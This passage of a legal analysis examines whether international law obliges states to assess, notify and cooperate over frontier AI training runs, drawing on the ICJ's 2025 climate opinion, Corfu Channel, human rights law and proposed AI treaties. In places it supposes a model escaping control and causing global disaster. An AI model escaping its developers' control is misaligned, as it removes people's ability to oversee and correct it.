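The ICJ's account of these duties differs from the Prevention Articles in ways that would matter for AI.

#### Assessment

Article 7 requires states to assess activities one at a time. The ICJ said that states must also assess the possible cumulative effects of the activities under their jurisdiction or control. They may do this through general procedures that cover many activities at once, but they should still assess particularly significant projects individually. A government could do the same for AI by reviewing its whole industry every year and examining the largest training runs separately.

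Adding risks together would matter most for open-weight models. Suppose that 1,000 companies in one state each run an altered copy of a downloaded model, and that each copy independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster. The risk from one copy might fall below the threshold in the Articles, but together the copies carry a risk of about 1%. On the ICJ's reasoning, the state could not ignore that total just because each copy's risk was small.

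But each state would still look only at its own activities. If ten states host frontier projects, somebody has to add up the ten results, and the ICJ did not give that task to any one state.

#### Notice

The Articles could require thousands of notices a year for just three rival AI projects. The ICJ was more selective about notice for climate change. It said that due diligence "sometimes" implies a duty to notify and consult, when a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and other states' views are necessary to decide on preventive measures. It considered notice particularly warranted when an activity significantly affects collective efforts, and gave the example of a change of policy on exploiting resources linked to emissions. Notice is also warranted for information that states need to cooperate.

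By analogy, a government might have to notify other states before abolishing its permit system for frontier AI or allowing the release of much more capable open-weight models. It would not necessarily have to notify them of every new model. The analogy is imperfect because the ICJ was able to assume that a collective effort on climate change already existed. States have shared climate targets that a change of policy can disrupt, but they have agreed on very little about catastrophic AI risk.

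#### Cooperation

The ICJ had previously stressed cooperation between states that share a river. It said cooperation was even more important for the climate system, which all states share, because uncoordinated efforts may not achieve a meaningful result. States do not have to conclude treaties, but they must make good-faith efforts to arrive at "appropriate forms of collective action". They have some discretion over the means, but they cannot treat their contribution as entirely voluntary and beyond scrutiny.

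This resembles the duty to negotiate in *Lake Lanoux*. But if the talks fail, Article 9(3) lets the state of origin go ahead, whereas the ICJ described a duty to cooperate that continues. States must keep developing a collective policy and keep reviewing whether the existing arrangements still serve their purpose. The ICJ also said that customary law provides the standard for deciding whether states need further treaties.

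If this duty to seek collective action in good faith covered AI, a government that proposed common safety limits and found no partners would have complied for the time being, but one that refused every discussion would be in a much weaker position. *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan*, a 2025 Opinio Juris blog post by international lawyers, accuses the US government of starting a nationalistic race in AI and deliberately undermining domestic and international regulation. If that description is fair, the conduct would be hard to reconcile with the duty.

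### Does the reasoning extend to AI?

Very few writers have addressed this question, and applications of the Prevention Articles by name to frontier AI are hard to find. The Opinio Juris post comes close in substance, calling artificial general intelligence a significant risk because the possible harm is enormous, even if the probability is low. Article 2(a) treats disasters the same way. Sayapin (2026), in *International Law for a Fragile World*, compares technological risk with ecological risk, since both cross borders, accumulate and may be irreversible, but adds that AI systems act autonomously. The argument below is therefore mostly an inference from the ICJ's reasoning.

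All states emit greenhouse gases, whereas only a few train frontier models, but this difference is a smaller obstacle to applying the duty than it seems. The ICJ stressed the number of contributors to climate change because it had to explain why a state is bound even when its own emissions hardly matter. A state hosting a project that could cause a global disaster on its own cannot argue that its contribution is negligible. It might argue instead that a rival would build the same model anyway, but in its climate judgment the European Court of Human Rights gave little weight to arguments based on other states' conduct. For a state with no developers, the duty might require little more than cooperation and some control over how people use AI on its territory.

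#### The general rule in *Corfu Channel*

The best legal argument for extending the duty comes from the Corfu Channel case. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the channel, and more than forty sailors died. In 1949 the ICJ held Albania responsible because it must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. The court said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used "for acts contrary to the rights of other States".

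In 2025 the ICJ listed *Corfu Channel*, which had nothing to do with pollution, between *Trail Smelter* and the nuclear weapons opinion among the sources of the duty to prevent environmental harm. If that duty grew out of a general rule against states letting their territory harm others, the same rule could also support a duty concerning AI.

*Corfu Channel* gives good support for a duty to act on a specific danger, for example by warning other countries that a model has escaped control or by stopping a gang that is running stolen weights. It gives much less support for a duty to require permits and assessments in advance. Albania knew of a minefield that endangered any ship that entered it, whereas a government that permits a training run knows only that a disaster is possible. It is also less clear that an accident in a lawful business is an "act contrary to the rights" of other states.

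Under the later law on risk, the required care rises with the risk. The ICJ confirmed this and endorsed the 2011 seabed mining opinion's rule against disregarding plausible signs of danger. But due diligence is only the standard for judging how a state carries out some other obligation, as a contribution to a debate on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law website, explains. Anyone who argues that governments owe due diligence over AI must therefore first show that those governments have a duty to prevent the harm in question.

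#### The limit to the environment

The ICJ consistently described the duty as one to prevent significant harm to the environment, and it framed the duty to cooperate in the same way. But an AI disaster would mainly hurt people. The ICJ's 1996 opinion treated human health as part of the environment, so the duty might cover an engineered pathogen that spreads through animals and water, though it would be odd to call an attack that shut down banks environmental harm.

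The opinion applies directly to one effect of AI, the greenhouse gases from powering data centres, so the law currently addresses a model's electricity use more fully than what the model might do. A preprint, *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers*, uses data on 247 projects to study carbon emissions and water use in light of the law on transboundary harm.

The Prevention Articles have the opposite gap. They protect people and property as well as the environment, but assume that the source and the victims are in different states. An advocate could combine the Articles' broader coverage of harm with the ICJ opinion's treatment of risk shared by all states. This is plausible because both draw on the customary duty of prevention, and the ICJ quoted the Commentary on the greater care expected of states with more resources. But the ICJ has not combined them this way,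 and a government could fairly argue that the court chose its words about the environment deliberately.

#### Disputed science

The ICJ based its stringent standard on a risk that it called "indisputably established", relying on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. But experts still disagree about whether loss of control over AI is possible.

Uncertainty about AI risk weakens the case for a stringent standard more than the case for any duty at all. The ICJ said that states should not delay preventive action because of scientific uncertainty where serious or irreversible damage threatens, and that they must actively seek the information they need to judge how likely and serious a harm is. For AI, the least controversial requirement would be to test dangerous models and fund research on them. A duty to refuse permits would need stronger evidence.

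Climate science was also less settled when states began to negotiate about climate change. Druzin and colleagues quote Vanuatu's UN ambassador, who said in 1991 that small islands could not wait for conclusive proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." His argument was sound, but the ICJ did not give its opinion until 34 years later, when the science was no longer in serious dispute. Supporters of a duty to prevent harm from AI may not have that long.

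#### The lack of detailed treaties

The ICJ drew much of the content of the customary duty from the climate treaties. States have agreed on a temperature goal of 1.5°C, and parties to the Paris Agreement must submit national plans that become more demanding over time. The ICJ thought that full compliance with the treaties suggests that a state is substantially meeting its customary duties too. A state that stays outside the treaties and does not cooperate in an equivalent way has to show that its policies meet those duties.

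No treaty or standard for AI is as precise. The Council of Europe adopted the first binding treaty on AI in 2024, but Druzin and colleagues point out that it does not specifically address the risk of extinction. The ICJ accepted that non-binding standards can also help define due diligence, and Just Security lists several for AI, including principles from the OECD and a code of conduct from the G7. Their provisions on safety, security and transparency are general. A court could use them to criticise a government that had no rules on testing, but not to decide whether a 0.1% chance of disaster was acceptable.

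#### Due diligence in cyberspace

Governments already disagree about whether a closely related duty is binding. In 2015 a UN group of experts proposed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful acts involving information technology. The wording is close to that of *Corfu Channel*, but the group presented it as a voluntary norm. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have since said that international law requires due diligence in cyberspace. Britain, Israel and New Zealand have doubted that a specific binding rule exists.

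The disagreement matters most for AI-assisted cyberattacks. If a state has no legal duty to stop hackers it knows about, it is hard to argue that the state must license the models they might use. The disagreement matters less for a pandemic, because the harm is a disease even if someone used a computer to help design the pathogen. How much it matters for loss of control depends on whether the system does its damage through networks or in the physical world.

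The climate opinion may influence this debate. The Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* (2026) says it probably carries major persuasive weight for cyber operations. States that wanted a narrow duty of prevention lost on climate change, but in that case the ICJ was able to build on its own earlier statement about areas beyond national control, and most participating states supported the wider view. Supporters of a binding duty in cyberspace have no equally clear precedent.

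### Solar geoengineering as a closer comparison

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space, for instance by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere from aircraft. *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?* (Sulyok, 2025) examines how the customary duty of prevention applies to it. One state could begin spraying alone and change the weather everywhere. Possible side effects include disrupted monsoons and damage to the ozone layer, and stopping suddenly would make temperatures rise rapidly.

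In several respects this is more like frontier AI than ordinary climate change is.

| | Climate change | Solar geoengineering | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could cause global harm? | All states together | One capable state | Any state with a sufficiently dangerous project |
| Has global harm begun? | Yes | No | No |
| Would the activity deliberately affect every country? | No | Yes, by cooling it | No |
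| How settled is the science? | Well settled | Large gaps | Experts disagree |
| Is there a treaty on the specific risk? | Yes | No | No |

Sulyok distinguishes three readings of the duty. The strictest bans deployment until states can rule out harm to other countries. A middle reading permits the technology if states adopt certain safeguards. The ILC's 2021 guidelines on the atmosphere support this reading, since they call for prudence, openness and environmental assessment. The weakest treats the law as a way to manage side effects, so a state may go ahead if it makes an assessment, takes some steps to reduce the harm and deals with the damage later.

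She argues against the weakest reading because the duty covers the risk of harm as well as harm that has already happened. She also cites the Bosnia genocide case, in which the ICJ said that a state cannot have met a duty to prevent something it actively took part in. She thinks there are strong arguments that deployment would be unlawful even without a special treaty.

A ban is harder to justify for AI than for spraying. Scientists can describe some of the harm that spraying would do, and some think harm to other countries is unavoidable. A developer training a model does not plan a disaster, and most training runs may never cause one. If a state had to be certain that a model would not cause a disaster, it could not permit any frontier model, and Article 9(3) of the Prevention Articles would have almost no role. The comparison with genocide would fit only if a government ran or supported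 a project knowing that it would do serious harm.

The middle reading better suits both AI and the Articles, which provide for permits, assessments and consultations. The ICJ's opinion, issued two months after Sulyok's article, gives this reading some further support. The ICJ said that states should use climate technologies that pose further risks "with prudence and caution", but did not say that states must give them up. This was a general remark, not a ruling on geoengineering.

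Sulyok also points out that states that signed a treaty allowing geoengineering could not use it to cancel their duties to states that had not agreed. Similarly, if the United States and China promised not to object to each other's AI projects, they would still owe the other 191 members of the United Nations whatever duty of prevention exists.

They could not easily change the customary rule by themselves either. A new rule needs general practice that includes the states whose interests it specially affects. Sulyok agrees with ICJ judge Christopher Weeramantry that it is unrealistic to count only states that possess a dangerous technology and leave out those that would suffer from it. On that view, a country with no AI industry has a say in how the law on AI develops.

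Geoengineering is a useful comparison but a weak precedent, because states have not settled how the duty to prevent harm applies to it. Switzerland withdrew a proposal for more research at the UN Environment Assembly in 2024 after African countries objected. That year, the EU's chief scientific advisers recommended an EU-wide moratorium on deployment. These are signs of caution, but they don't establish a rule that could be applied to AI.

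### A duty based on the right to life

Druzin and colleagues avoid many of these difficulties by starting from human rights. Their argument has two parts.

The precautionary principle has spread beyond environmental law. Treaties on chemicals and biotechnology now contain versions of it, and a World Trade Organization agreement lets states take provisional health measures when the evidence is incomplete. Druzin and colleagues conclude that precaution is a general principle of international law and covers dangerous technologies, including AI.

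The second part is the right to life, which obliges states to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them arbitrarily. The threat can come from a private company or a natural disaster, and it need not be imminent. In a case brought by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, the UN Human Rights Committee considered dangers from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said that a state can be responsible for significant damage that activities on its territory cause to people abroad. The European Court of Human Rights has held that a state needs rules on "the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" of dangerous activities.

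Together, these rulings would oblige a government to regulate frontier AI before anyone could prove that it was likely to cause a catastrophe. The result is much like Articles 6 and 7, but relying on the rulings has two advantages. They protect people directly, so there is no need to describe deaths as environmental harm. They also protect the population of the state where the developer works, which the Prevention Articles leave out. The duty applies however many states could be the source of the catastrophe, because each government owes it for the activities it controls.

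#### Objections to precaution

Druzin and colleagues themselves report several objections. Some scholars think precaution in general international law applies only to the environment. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general or customary principle. The ICJ's 2025 opinion strengthens the principle, but only within the duty to prevent environmental harm.

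It is also unclear what precaution requires. On a weaker interpretation, a state may regulate an uncertain risk, even if a trading partner complains, but does not have to. A stronger version would require developers to prove that a model is safe before release. Druzin and colleagues find this logical because the developer has most of the information, but they admit it lacks enough international support. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on a river, the ICJ held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof.

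Other critics object to giving up AI's benefits, which they consider certain and substantial, to avoid a danger they consider speculative. They say regulators should wait until they know more. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued that a strong precautionary principle can be paralysing because inaction carries risks too. Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein himself makes an exception for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. That is a fair answer in principle, but it does not settle how much benefit a government should give up, and they leave the form of regulation to later work.

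#### Objections to using the right to life

The European Court has sometimes used a narrower test, asking whether the authorities knew or should have known of "a real and immediate risk" to particular people. Druzin and colleagues think this test applies to police protection of individuals and a wider one to dangers facing society. Case law supports them well where the danger is a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes, but in those cases nobody seriously doubted that the danger was physically possible. The Human Rights Committee expressly endorsed precaution only for environmental damage, climate change and unsustainable development.

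Druzin and colleagues also see a practical advantage in the many courts and committees that already hear human rights complaints. But these bodies have little authority over the United States and China, the countries that matter most for frontier AI. Neither the European nor the Inter-American Court can give binding judgments against either country. China has signed the main UN treaty containing the right to life but has not ratified it. The United States has ratified it, but does not let individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee and has long maintained that the treaty does not protect people outside US territory. The argument against either government would therefore have to rely largely on the right to life as customary law, where the right's reach across borders is much less certain than in the regional courts' decisions.

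## Who could bring a claim when every state is exposed?

If one state neglects a duty to prevent AI harm, the duty is of little use to the other 192 states unless one of them can respond to the breach. The Prevention Articles do not specify who may complain of a breach. The ILC dealt with that in its separate articles on state responsibility, also adopted in 2001, which the United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) prints with the ILC's commentary. These articles set out what happens when a state breaks an obligation that comes from another source, so they help with AI only if the duty of prevention covers AI harm.

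A state "invokes" another's responsibility by taking a formal step, such as presenting a specific claim or starting a court case. Any government may protest informally without a special legal right. A claimant must notify the other state of its claim. A state that knows of a breach but does nothing may eventually lose the right to claim.

### Injured states and other states

Under Article 42 of the ILC's articles on state responsibility, a state can be "injured" in three ways. Another state may breach an obligation owed to it individually, such as the duty to protect its embassy. Another state may breach a collective obligation in a way that specially affects it, as when illegal pollution of the high seas reaches its beaches. Or the breach of a collective obligation may radically change the position of all the other states to which it is owed. The usual example is a disarmament treaty, where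 each party disarms only because the others do. If one party cheats, all the others are injured, even if none suffers measurable damage.

Suppose state A lets a developer start a frontier training run without any assessment, and state D, which has no AI developers, objects. The disarmament model does not fit well, because D can supervise AI on its own territory whatever A does. The ILC expected obligations that fit this model to arise mostly under treaties. A treaty limiting computing power for training would be a good candidate, since each party would probably hold back only if its rivals did.

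D would also struggle to show that the breach specially affects it. According to the United Nations commentary, the effect must distinguish a state from the generality of other states, and a risk that threatens every country equally doesn't do that. Read literally, this test would mean that the more widely a disaster spread, the fewer states could claim as injured. The ICJ avoided that result in its 2025 climate opinion, which accepted that all states suffer from climate change but said each injured state may still claim separately.

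D's better argument is that A owes the duty of prevention to each endangered state individually, as Canada owed it to the United States in *Trail Smelter*. A could answer that a duty owed in identical terms to 192 states is collective. The ILC's commentary does not settle the point, though it says that rules on shared rivers may create individual obligations between one riverside state and another.

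If D is not injured, it could rely on Article 48, which allows any state to claim if the obligation protects a collective interest of a group it belongs to or is owed to the international community as a whole (erga omnes). States can claim separately. The ILC cites the *Wimbledon* case, which arose after Germany refused a ship passage through the Kiel Canal. France won damages because a French national had borne the loss. Japan had no economic interest in the voyage and asked only for a declaration.

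### Is preventing AI harm an obligation owed to all states?

No international court appears to have recognised the prevention of AI harm as an obligation owed to all states. In 1970 the ICJ gave examples of such obligations, including the bans on aggression and genocide and respect for basic human rights, such as protection from slavery and racial discrimination. It later added respect for the right of peoples to self-determination.

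In 2025 the ICJ extended the category of obligations owed to all states to include states' obligations to protect the climate system from greenhouse gases. Brunnée notes that the court had never before said this about preventing environmental harm beyond national jurisdiction. In her view, it follows that all harm prevention obligations, including the duties to assess risks, notify and cooperate, are owed to all states.

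The ICJ's stated reason for including climate change in the category was that all states have a common interest in "global environmental commons like the atmosphere and the high seas". An AI disaster would mainly hurt people inside states, so that reason does not directly cover AI. D would have to argue that the category rests on shared danger, and that the atmosphere is only one way for harm to reach everyone. The ILC expected the list of such obligations to grow, and this extension is reasonable, but no court has made it.

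The right to life offers another basis for a claim, because the ICJ's 1970 examples included basic human rights. If Druzin and colleagues are correct that this right obliges states to regulate AI, it would be easier to argue that every state may complain when one fails to do so.

In September 2026 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, said that advanced AI could pose an existential risk. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that he urged the countries that host AI development to agree on things the technology must never do. His appeal does not show that states already accept an obligation.

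### Objecting to a training run before any harm

A's first defence would probably be that no harm has occurred. But under the ICJ's climate opinion, a state can be in breach before any harm occurs, and damage matters only when a state claims reparation. A also could not avoid responsibility by pointing out that the developer is a private company, because the wrongful act would be A's own failure to regulate.

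This means, however, that the training run itself is not the breach. The ICJ made the same distinction for greenhouse gases, where the wrongful act is the failure to protect the climate and not the emissions. D would therefore have to show what A failed to do, and its remedies would follow from that failure:

- **A declaration.** A court could declare that A had broken its duty.
- **Performance.** A must still do what it failed to do. The ICJ said that a court could order a state with an inadequate climate plan to adopt a proper one. Similarly, a court might order A to assess the training run and notify other states.
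- **Cessation.** A must end a breach that is continuing. This can include revoking official measures, so A might have to withdraw a permit.
- **Guarantees of non-repetition.** In appropriate circumstances, A might have to promise, for example, to require assessments by law in future.

None of these remedies automatically stops the training. A could propose to end the breach by carrying out the missing assessment while the developer continues. D would reply that an assessment is supposed to inform the decision to start, so only a pause would remedy the breach. D's argument is much stronger if a careful government would have refused the permit altogether.

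If training has finished, D may want A to have the weights deleted. This looks like restitution, a form of reparation that restores the earlier situation, and the ICJ requires proof of damage for reparation. D could instead argue that A remains in breach as long as it allows the developer to keep or run an unassessed model. Deletion or secure storage would then be a way to end the breach.

Before any harm occurs, it makes little difference to these remedies whether D is an injured state. The difference appears afterwards.

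| | Before harm | After harm |
|---|---|---|
| Injured state | Performance, cessation and guarantees | The same, plus reparation for its own losses |
| Any other state, if the obligation is owed to all | Performance, cessation and guarantees | The same, plus reparation for the injured states or people, but none for itself |

Injured states can also take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps meant to make the responsible state comply. The articles on state responsibility leave open whether states that are not injured may take them too, which matters if no court can hear the case.

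### Many wrongdoers and many victims

The ICJ rejected some governments' argument that too many states cause and suffer from climate change for the rules on responsibility to work. Each injured state may claim separately against every state whose wrongful act contributed to the damage, and it can pursue one of them without pursuing the rest.

Earlier cases support holding one state responsible even when others contributed to the harm. Nauru sued Australia alone over phosphate mining on the island, although Britain and New Zealand had shared responsibility for governing it. Australia settled for an amount equal to the full claim, and the other two governments later agreed to contribute. In *Corfu Channel*, Yugoslavia appears to have laid the mines, but nobody suggested that this reduced Albania's responsibility for failing to warn the ships.

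There is no general rule, however, that each wrongdoer must pay for the whole loss. The ICJ has said that in some situations a court should divide responsibility for the injury among those who caused it. But under a treaty on space objects, if two states' objects collide and damage a third state, that state may claim the entire compensation from either of them. An AI treaty could adopt the same rule, so that victims would not have to work out each state's share.

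To obtain compensation, an injured state must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and its loss. Some governments said this was impossible for climate change, and others wanted the ICJ to presume causation. The ICJ accepted neither view. A claimant must first show that climate change caused the event, which science can often establish, and then show how much of the damage is due to a particular state. The ICJ thought the second step was possible partly because scientists can calculate each state's total emissions.

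For loss of control, the second step might be easier. If ten states host frontier projects and one model causes a disaster, the damage comes from that model and does not have to be divided among the ten. If the other nine states also broke their duties, they would have to correct those failures, but they would owe compensation only if the failures contributed to the damage.

A claimant would face two other problems. Investigators might be unable to identify the model, especially if the disaster destroyed the records or involved an altered copy of an open-weight model. Even if they identified it, the claimant would have to connect the loss to the government's failure as well as to the model. If A had skipped an assessment that would not have detected the danger, A could argue that its breach made no difference.

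No state has to publish anything comparable to a national emissions inventory for cumulative harms such as AI-generated falsehoods across the web. When the size of a loss is uncertain, the ICJ may, in exceptional cases, award a lump sum within the range that the evidence supports, but only if the claimant has already proved causation.

### Can a state with its own frontier programme complain?

Suppose state B objects, but has a frontier AI programme that it supervises no better than A supervises its own. A would call the claim hypocritical, which is a good political answer but a rather weak legal one.

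The closest rule is Article 39 on state responsibility, which requires a court deciding on reparation to take account of any wilful or negligent conduct by the injured state that contributed to the damage. In the ILC's example, a state unlawfully detains a ship, and the captain's negligence damages it during the detention. The detaining state may only have to return the ship in its damaged condition.

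Article 39 affects the form or amount of reparation, not the right to claim. Before any harm occurs, B cannot have contributed to any damage, so the rule would not prevent B from asking for an assessment. After a disaster, B's programme would matter only if it helped to cause B's loss. If A's model escaped and shut down B's hospitals, it would be irrelevant that B had a similar model. But compensation could be lower if B had negligently left known flaws in the hospitals' software.

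A might also rely on "clean hands", the idea that a court should refuse to help a claimant guilty of similar misconduct. States have raised this argument several times before the ICJ, which has never upheld it. In 2023 the court rejected the United States' clean-hands defence in Iran's case over frozen assets.

The argument is particularly unsuitable for an obligation owed to all states. If A and B could excuse each other's carelessness, the other 191 states would lose protection because of conduct that was not theirs. A would do better to bring its own claim against B. B's record could still weaken its case on the merits, as it would in consultations under Article 10(f). B would therefore have good reason to improve its supervision before suing. D, which has no programme, would be the more convincing claimant.

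### Which body could hear the claim?

#### A fact-finding commission

If A and D cannot agree within six months on how to settle their dispute, D can insist on the fact-finding commission in Article 19 of the Prevention Articles. Each party nominates one member, and the nominees choose a chairperson from another country. A cannot block the process by refusing to nominate anyone, because after three months D could ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint a one-person commission.

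The ILC explains in the United Nations text of the Commentary that such commissions can usually hold hearings, question witnesses and visit sites. These powers would be useful for AI, where governments may disagree about what a model can do. The rules on membership are better suited to disputes between a few states. If several states on one side cannot agree on a joint member, each may nominate its own, and the other side may match their number. With 192 states against A, the commission could have 385 members.

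A more basic weakness of Article 19 is that states have not made the articles into a treaty, and the duty to accept a commission would be hard to establish as customary law. State A could therefore decline to take part. If it accepted the procedure but did not cooperate, the commission would still not exist for at least nine months.

#### The International Court of Justice

The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have consented. They can consent for a single dispute, through a treaty clause, or by a general declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction in advance. In July 2024, the United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* listed 74 states with such declarations, but not the United States or China.

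The United States accepted the court's general jurisdiction in 1946 but gave notice in October 1985 that it was withdrawing. The withdrawal took effect on 7 April 1986, according to the editorial comment *The United States Should Accept, by a New Declaration, the General Compulsory Jurisdiction of the World Court*. The US government said it would still take part in cases under treaties that provide for them. China's position goes back to 1972, when the People's Republic told the UN that it did not recognise the previous Chinese government's 1946 declaration.

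So D could not sue either of the two main host states over a training run unless a treaty clause covered the dispute. An AI treaty could supply one. D might have a better chance against another host, such as Australia, which has accepted the court's jurisdiction with some exceptions and is a likely location for data centres. If a US company trained a dangerous model there, D could consider a claim against Australia, as long as D had made its own declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction at least a year before filing. But the court could not hear the case if it first had to rule on the conduct of the United States.

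A state's consent to the ICJ's jurisdiction does not guarantee that the court will hear a claim against it. The Marshall Islands sued Britain, which has also accepted the court's jurisdiction, for failing to negotiate on nuclear disarmament. In 2016 the court dismissed the case because the Marshall Islands had not established that a dispute existed. *Dissenting opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade* (2016) disagrees entirely with that decision. D would be wise to send A a detailed claim and wait for an answer before going to court.

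The ICJ can order temporary measures while a case is pending, but only if it appears to have jurisdiction. These measures might in principle include a pause in training.

#### An advisory opinion

Under Article 96 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly can ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on a legal question. It does not need the consent of the states whose conduct prompted the request, and the United States and China have no veto in the Assembly. The Assembly does not appear to have made such a request about AI. It could usefully ask whether the duty of prevention covers AI harm to people inside states, and whether states owe that duty to all other states.

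An advisory opinion would not be a judgment against any state. In the climate proceedings, the ICJ said that establishing the responsibility of individual states was not its task. An advisory opinion would also not bind states, although courts and governments would find it hard to ignore.

The reaction to the climate opinion shows how much support a request might attract and who might resist it. On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution welcoming the opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. *UN Initiates Follow Up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change* (International Institute for Sustainable Development, 2026) reports that the United States voted against the resolution, objecting that it treated non-binding conclusions as obligations and calling the court's approach an overreach into state sovereignty. China did not vote against it.

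The ICJ delivered the climate opinion almost 28 months after the Assembly's request. A developer that finished a new frontier model every two months would finish about fourteen in that time. An advisory opinion would therefore probably come too late for the project that prompted it, though it could guide governments on later ones.

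## What could supplement or replace the Articles?

States could keep the Prevention Articles and set up an international body to handle the notices and consultations, though state A would still decide for itself whether to go ahead with a project. They could instead adopt common limits on AI that apply wherever a developer works, which would settle part of that question before A had a project to consider. Or they could agree on a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. Those protocols could leave the decision to A or set common limits.

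### A central body for notices and consultations

Under this arrangement, A would file one notice with an international body, which would pass it to every other government, collect the replies and hold a single round of consultations. Three rival projects would file 18 notices a year instead of 3,456. Under the Commentary, states can already exchange information through an international organisation when an activity might affect many of them, so the text would not have to change.

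The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a working model from nuclear law. Under it, a state may warn others directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which passes the information on. States adopted the convention in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, and it came into force a month later.

A body with its own specialists could check developers' loss-of-control tests for all governments, few of which can do so themselves. It could also add up the risks from projects in different countries, which neither the Articles nor the ICJ assigned to any one state. A state might be more willing to show sensitive results to a small vetted staff than to 192 other governments.

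The International Health Regulations partly address the problem of governments that avoid finding a risk. A state must report a possible international health emergency to the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing it, but the WHO can also act on information from other sources and ask the government to confirm it. An AI body with the same power could question A about a project after a leak or a whistleblower's report, though it could not make A answer truthfully.

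GCSP argues for starting with practical measures of this kind. States almost never begin by negotiating a comprehensive regime for a new technology, and the regimes for civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all grew out of narrower steps. A New York law already gives AI developers about 72 hours to report serious incidents, and governments could adopt a common definition of such incidents and a common reporting deadline without waiting for a treaty.

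Even if it was unclear which state was the state of origin, each state would have to file for the activities under its control. The body could notice when two states hosting the same training run had each left the filing to the other. It could also circulate warnings about harm to the ocean or an orbit, although the Articles would not require anyone to send them.

One objection is that faster notification would not stop a dangerous project, since Article 9(3) would still let A go ahead after consultations failed. Supporters could reply that a public warning from an expert body would make it much harder for A to claim due diligence, because a careful government does not disregard plausible signs of danger. That would put some pressure on A, but a government determined to win a race might accept the criticism. Governments could also choose not to take part, and if only the careful ones filed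 notices, the body would underestimate the total risk.

### A framework convention with later protocols

The climate treaties follow this pattern, with a regular conference of the parties where states negotiate further agreements.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a treaty for AI. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published the paper. The convention would have three aims: sharing AI's benefits, reducing global risks, and giving the world's population a fair say in the main decisions. An early protocol on safety would sort AI systems by the danger they pose to the global public.

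| Risk | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common restrictions |
| Manageable | Licences that meet global standards, which national authorities could issue |
| Tolerable | Development and use only in an international joint laboratory |
| Unacceptable | No development anywhere until safeguards are adequate |

A political council would set the thresholds, a scientific commission would assess the risks, and an agency would write standards and monitor compliance. An adjudicator would settle disputes.

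#### What would change for the state of origin

The safety protocol's central duty would be much stricter than Article 9. No state could allow an AI system that posed an unacceptable risk within its "sphere of effective control" unless the international community authorized it. State A could no longer go ahead with such a system just because talks had failed.

This wording also works better when it is unclear which state the risk comes from. If a developer spread a training run over three countries, each country would have to stop the part it controlled, and nobody would need to decide which was the main source. The protocol would also protect A's own population, which the Articles do not. To cover damage that affects only the ocean or an orbit, states would need a wider definition of harm or a separate protocol.

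Cass-Beggs and colleagues leave the acceptable level of risk to political debate, but they mention a standard from the nuclear industry, where the chance of severe core damage must typically be below one in 10,000 per year. State A's hypothetical project had a 1% chance of disaster, which is a hundred times that limit, although the 1% covers the whole project rather than a single year. A global catastrophe would also be far worse than a damaged reactor.

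Under the proposal, regulators would follow the most cautious reasonable estimate when scientists disagree. A therefore could not rely on its own experts' lower figure, even in good faith. Global benefits would also have to justify global risks. In the hypothetical case, the expected result was a net gain for A but a net loss for the world, so the council should refuse.

#### The problem of slow protocols

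Later in 2024, Villalobos and Maas's *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* asked whether a framework convention was the right kind of treaty for AI. The main attraction of such a convention was political, since rivals can sign general commitments before they agree on details. Scientists also have time to learn more before anyone drafts the protocols. Without a shared treaty, Villalobos and Maas thought the United States and its allies might form one regime while China led another with countries in the Global South.

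The disadvantage of a framework convention is that its protocols can take many years to follow. The Kyoto Protocol came into force 11 years after the climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. Two protocols to the biodiversity convention took 10 and 21 years. The ozone treaties were much faster, as states signed the Montreal Protocol less than three years after the Vienna Convention. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states choose a framework convention because they are deadlocked, so agreeing on protocols is likely to be difficult too.

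General treaties can also leave out the most dangerous activities. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, for example, has exceptions for private companies, national security and work before deployment, and training a frontier model can fall under all three.

They propose a hybrid. Where states already agreed, the first treaty would set detailed obligations, such as a ban on highly advanced systems that might pursue goals their developers did not intend. It would also list further protocols that states would have to negotiate, perhaps by fixed dates, and an institution would check compliance from the start.

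A hybrid would avoid much of the delay only if states were already willing to accept a verified ban on dangerous systems in the first treaty. In that case, they would have solved the hardest problem without needing a framework. Otherwise, the hybrid would contain only the general promises that Villalobos and Maas wanted to avoid. It would still give states without frontier AI a permanent place in the negotiations, which they lack when a few powerful governments make separate deals.

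### The same limits in every country

A treaty could instead restrict the activity directly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a cap on the computing power a developer may use to train a model. China and the NATO members would sign, but some other states with less capacity to build frontier AI might not.

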